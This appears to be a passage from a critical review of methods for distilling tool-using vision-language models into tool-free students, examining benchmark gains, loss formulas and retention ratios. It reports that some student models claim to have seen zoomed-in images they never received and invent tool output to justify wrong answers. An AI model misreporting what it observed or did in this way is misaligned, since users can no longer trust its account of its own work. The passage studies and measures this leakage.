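The reward for attention raised the final average by 1.4 points, but the whole gain came from one test of matching object parts, where the score rose from 20.8% to 36.9%. The average over the other nine tests fell slightly. The experiment also didn't include a version that went straight from the untrained model to reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the traces helped that last stage.

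The student's attention overlapped more with the correct region than the untrained model's did (0.269 against 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is weak evidence that the student reads the region better, because training targeted this overlap. When GPT-4o sorted the mistakes by type, it attributed almost as many to perception for the V2T student (364) as for the text-trained model (366), which suggests that training on the traces barely improved perception. Most of the student's improvement was in spatial relations and reasoning.

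The student's wording can also mislead. When asked about the colour of distant traffic lights, it correctly answered red, but it wrote that "the zoomed-in image clearly shows the traffic lights" when it had no zoomed-in image. It had learned the phrase from traces that did have one, and would presumably write the same sentence about lights too small to make out.

### Do the teacher's images get in the way?

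A second reason to remove intermediate images, according to Yang and colleagues, is that the images increasingly interfere with the reasoning that follows. If so, a student without tools could be better as well as faster than a teacher with them.

The first test compares how well a model predicts the same written reasoning with and without the extra images. The average loss per token was 0.38 higher with three images than without them, and 5.99 higher with nine. On the usual natural-log scale, an increase of 5.99 makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. A model that predicts this poorly should hardly be able to reason, so the second test, which measures answers, matters more.

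In that test, the model received the first three, five or seven steps of a correct trace and completed the rest. The table shows its accuracy.

| Task and steps supplied | With the images | Without the images | Images with a grey border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, 3 | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Counting objects, 5 | 60% | 62% | 56% |
| Counting objects, 7 | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| Connect Four, 3 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
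| Connect Four, 5 | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Connect Four, 7 | 14% | 16% | 10% |

With the images, accuracy barely changed on counting and rose on Connect Four. The images lost their advantage because accuracy without them rose faster. We'd expect this if the correct text gradually states what the images show, making them redundant, even if the images do no harm. The differences are also small. Every figure is a multiple of two, so each task may have had 50 questions, in which case the six-point deficit on counting is three questions.

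The grey borders give better evidence of interference, since they lowered accuracy in all six rows. But on counting, the drop shrank from 18 points to 2 as the number of images increased, whereas a cumulative effect would have made it grow. Irrelevant image content probably hurts accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that a useful crop hurts more the later it comes.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

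V2T's student learns by continuing correct traces, though in use it has to continue its own writing, mistakes included. *On-policy self-distillation* trains it on that writing instead. The student first writes an attempt from the image and question. A frozen copy of the original model then acts as the teacher. It goes through the same attempt with extra information, such as a crop or a record of tool calls, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss for an attempt y is

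ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, E, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where x is the image and question, E is the extra information, |y| is the number of tokens, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

This gives the student feedback at every token, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing detail. Suppose two photographs look identical to the student, but the right needle is at 4.8 bar in one and 5.2 in the other. With a crop, the teacher gives the true reading a probability of 0.90, and gives 0.05 each to the other reading and to "I can't tell". The average loss over both photographs is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric means of the teacher's, which are √(0.90 × 0.05), or about 0.21, for each reading and 0.05 for "I can't tell". Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 45% for each reading and 10%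 for "I can't tell". Training would therefore teach the student to guess, even if it had initially answered "I can't tell".

*SpatialOPSD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for questions about viewpoints and camera movement. The extra information came from SpatialClaw, an agent that writes and runs Python code with tools for 3D reconstruction and outlining objects. The agent ran on the same model as the student, Qwen3.5-9B. It answered 5,008 of 10,000 training questions correctly, compared with 4,384 for the model without tools. But the model alone got 1,464 questions right that the agent got wrong. The researchers kept the agent's 5,008 successful runs.

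In one run, the question was which way the camera had moved between two views. The reconstruction tool returned a sideways movement of −0.377 and a depth movement of −0.428, which in its coordinates means left and forward. Qwen3.5-9B then summarized the run without stating the answer. Its instructions were to copy exactly every value the reasoning relied on, because the student has no tools and can't recalculate them. If the student later writes that the camera moved to the right, a teacher with −0.377 in its summary can put its probability on "left". A summary that said only that the camera "moved a little" wouldn't help the teacher make that correction.

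Exact values also give the student something to copy. With the basic method, the student tended to reproduce material from tool runs it had never made, and in one example it invented tool output to justify a wrong answer. Li and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they flag any passage of at least 32 tokens that copies the extra information or repeats the student's own earlier text. They can then leave the passage out of the loss, penalize it, or both.

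| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy on two tests | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | – |
| Basic self-distillation | 50.7% | 82.7% |
| Flagged passages left out | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| Flagged passages penalized | 51.5% | 6.7% |
| Both | 51.9% | 9.1% |

The most accurate version leaked in 73.6% of cases, so choosing by accuracy would have meant picking a student whose output regularly includes measurements nobody made. The researchers chose the last version instead. Its low leakage doesn't prove that its statements are true, because a 32-token rule will miss an invented distance that is only a few tokens long.

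Summaries worked slightly better than the alternatives. Average accuracy was 50.2% when the teacher received the full log instead, and 50.3% when it received only the measured facts and the answer. It was 50.4% when the teacher received only a description of the strategy, without the measurements or tool images. That was a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 6 for the summaries. On ViewSpatial, a benchmark that didn't supply any training questions, the strategy description beat the summaries by 47.4% to 46.8%. Apparently, much of what this student learned was how to approach a question about viewpoints, and little of it depended on what the tools had measured.

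### Learning from close-ups

Wei and colleagues train the student by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its answers instead of giving it traces to imitate. Their system finds small regions that contain an object, typically less than a tenth of the picture, and has large VLMs write questions and answers from the close-up alone. It keeps the questions on which the VLMs agree and pairs each one with the whole image, with a box drawn around the region. The student trains on 74,000 of these questions and is tested without the box.

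Training never rewards a particular sentence about a crop, so it does less to teach the student to claim that it made one. The researchers also kept the training images at full resolution, so the student's input contained the detail.

ZoomBench has both the whole image and the correct crop for each of its 845 questions. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 37.9% to 58.1% with the whole image and from 63.1% to 73.4% with the crop. The 10.3-point gain with the crop can't come from better finding, because the crop already shows the relevant region. So roughly half of the 20.2-point gain on whole images came from better finding, and the rest from reading or answering better.

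A student trained on 10,000 questions written from close-ups scored 52.9% on ZoomBench, compared with 41.0% when the large VLMs worked from whole images. On HR-Bench 4K, however, the two students were less than a point apart. ZoomBench comes from the same question-writing process as the training data, so it probably overstates the method's benefit, although people checked its answers.

*Thinking Without Images* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines close-ups with self-distillation in a method called Imagine-OPD. The student writes which region it would inspect and what a closer look would show. The teacher copy processes this text with access to the real crops and the correct answer. Li and colleagues describe several related methods, including *Vision-OPD* and *RP-OPSD*, whose teachers receive high-resolution crops, and *Visual-OPSD*, whose teacher receives written rationales.

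Training a model to imagine observations could teach it to hallucinate, but the choice of questions reduces that risk. Cai and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly from the whole image in at least two of four attempts. In most of these, the student could probably see the detail, so the training made its unreliable perception more reliable. On V*, the training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 80.1% to 88.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model, which started at 86.4%, gained one point, or about two questions.

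The claim that the students have the best average among the compared models, including commercial ones, is doubtful. Three of the four overall scores listed for Gemini-3-Flash are identical to those for the older Gemini-2.5-Flash. Wei and colleagues report far higher scores for Gemini-3-Flash on the same three benchmarks, which would put it ahead of both students.

### How much of the tools' gain survives?

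To compare these methods, write B for the score of the model without tools, T for the score with tools and S for the tool-free student's score. The share of the gain that the student keeps is

(S − B) / (T − B).

Li and colleagues instead divide S by T and report that their student retains 91% of the agent's performance. The untrained model already reaches 80% by that measure. The student keeps 53% of the agent's gain over the untrained model.

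The "three tests" in the table are V*, HR-Bench 4K and HR-Bench 8K. Wei and colleagues measured the scores with tools by giving the untrained VLM a crop tool. Their scores for the untrained VLMs match those reported by Cai and colleagues, so the two methods can share a baseline.

| Method and test | Without tools (B) | With tools or crops (T) | Tool-free student (S) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
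| Visual Program Distillation, GQA | 63.3% | Lower than the student | 64.9% | – |
| V2T, ten tests | 57.8% | Not reported | 61.8% | – |
| SpatialOPSD, MindCube-Tiny | 48.3% | 62.9% | 56.9% | 59% |
| SpatialOPSD, ViewSpatial | 43.4% | 51.6% | 46.8% | 41% |
| Zooming without Zooming, ZoomBench, 8B | 37.9% | 63.1% | 58.1% | 80% |
| Zooming without Zooming, three tests, 4B | 77.1% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 183% |
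| Zooming without Zooming, three tests, 8B | 80.0% | 83.5% | 85.8% | 168% |
| Imagine-OPD, three tests, 4B | 77.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 150% |
| Imagine-OPD, three tests, 8B | 80.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 100% |

V2T's student beat its teacher, but V2T tested the teacher without the intermediate images it had been trained to use, so no share is given for this paper.

The shares of 100% and above compare a trained student with an untrained tool user, so they also include any gain from training on thousands of questions about small details. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning on the questions from DeepEyes, without using close-ups to write the answers. This model averaged 84.5% on the three tests, which is 128% of the tool's gain by the same formula. A model can therefore beat the tool on these benchmarks without learning anything from crops. On ZoomBench, the same model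 kept only 31% of the gain from a correct crop, compared with 80% for the close-up method. That difference is better evidence that close-ups teach something extra, though the reservation about who wrote the benchmark still applies.

Switching off the tools of a model that trained with them gives another estimate. DeepEyes averaged 74.4% on four benchmarks with its crops and 72.4% without them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, averages 69.7%, so DeepEyes kept 57% of its gain without any attempt to distil it. On V* alone, where small details matter most, it kept 38%. (The 57% figure uses the 60.8% that Wei and colleagues report for the fourth benchmark in their main results. Their comparison table lists 58.3%, which appears to be the score on the benchmark's Chinese version.)

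### New tasks and finer detail

A student can do well on a familiar kind of question by learning which answers are common. If most gauges in the training photographs read about 5 bar, "5 bar" is a good guess even when the needle is too blurry to read. Testing on new tasks helps to reveal this kind of guessing, and the table suggests that the student keeps less of its gain there. SpatialOPSD kept 59% of the gain on MindCube, which supplied its training questions, and 41% on ViewSpatial.

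Ordinary training on written reasoning did much worse overall. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 4,459 correct explanations by a larger VLM. This copy beat SpatialOPSD on MindCube, 58.1% to 56.9%, but fell to 37.0% on ViewSpatial, more than six points below the untrained model. Over four further benchmarks, its average fell from 64.4% to 38.4%. Scores that low may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. SpatialOPSD averaged 64.7% on the same four, barely above the untrained model.

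V2T's results on new tasks are harder to interpret because it is unclear which puzzles the student trained on. On held-out questions of four kinds, the student averaged 75.5% and the untrained model 57.6%. According to Yang and colleagues, the teacher trained on many kinds of puzzle but the student only on visual search. Yet the student's score rose by 16 points on visual search and by 36 on puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. If the student in this test had trained only on visual search, it improved greatly on puzzles it had never practised, with a teacher that scored only 65.8% on them. If it had trained on the other puzzles too, the gains were on familiar tasks.

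Handling higher-resolution images is a separate question from handling new tasks, and the results are mixed. V2T capped its training images at about a million pixels, which would make the gauge photograph about 1,157 pixels wide and each dial 58 pixels across. Training on the text of the traces under this cap lowered the score on HR-Bench 8K by almost 17 points. The small images and the change in writing style may both have contributed. Imagine-OPD's students improved by about five points on the same benchmark.

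But a large test image still contains the detail, if the model receives it at full size. The main results of these five papers don't cover the harder case, where the teacher's close-up shows detail that the student's image has lost. A test would give the student the gauge photograph at 1,280 and at 512 pixels wide, ask for each reading and the difference between them, and accept "I can't tell" as an answer. A student that has learned to look should give readings at the larger size and often decline at the smaller one. If it gives readings just as readily at both sizes, it has learned to imitate the wording of the teacher's observations.
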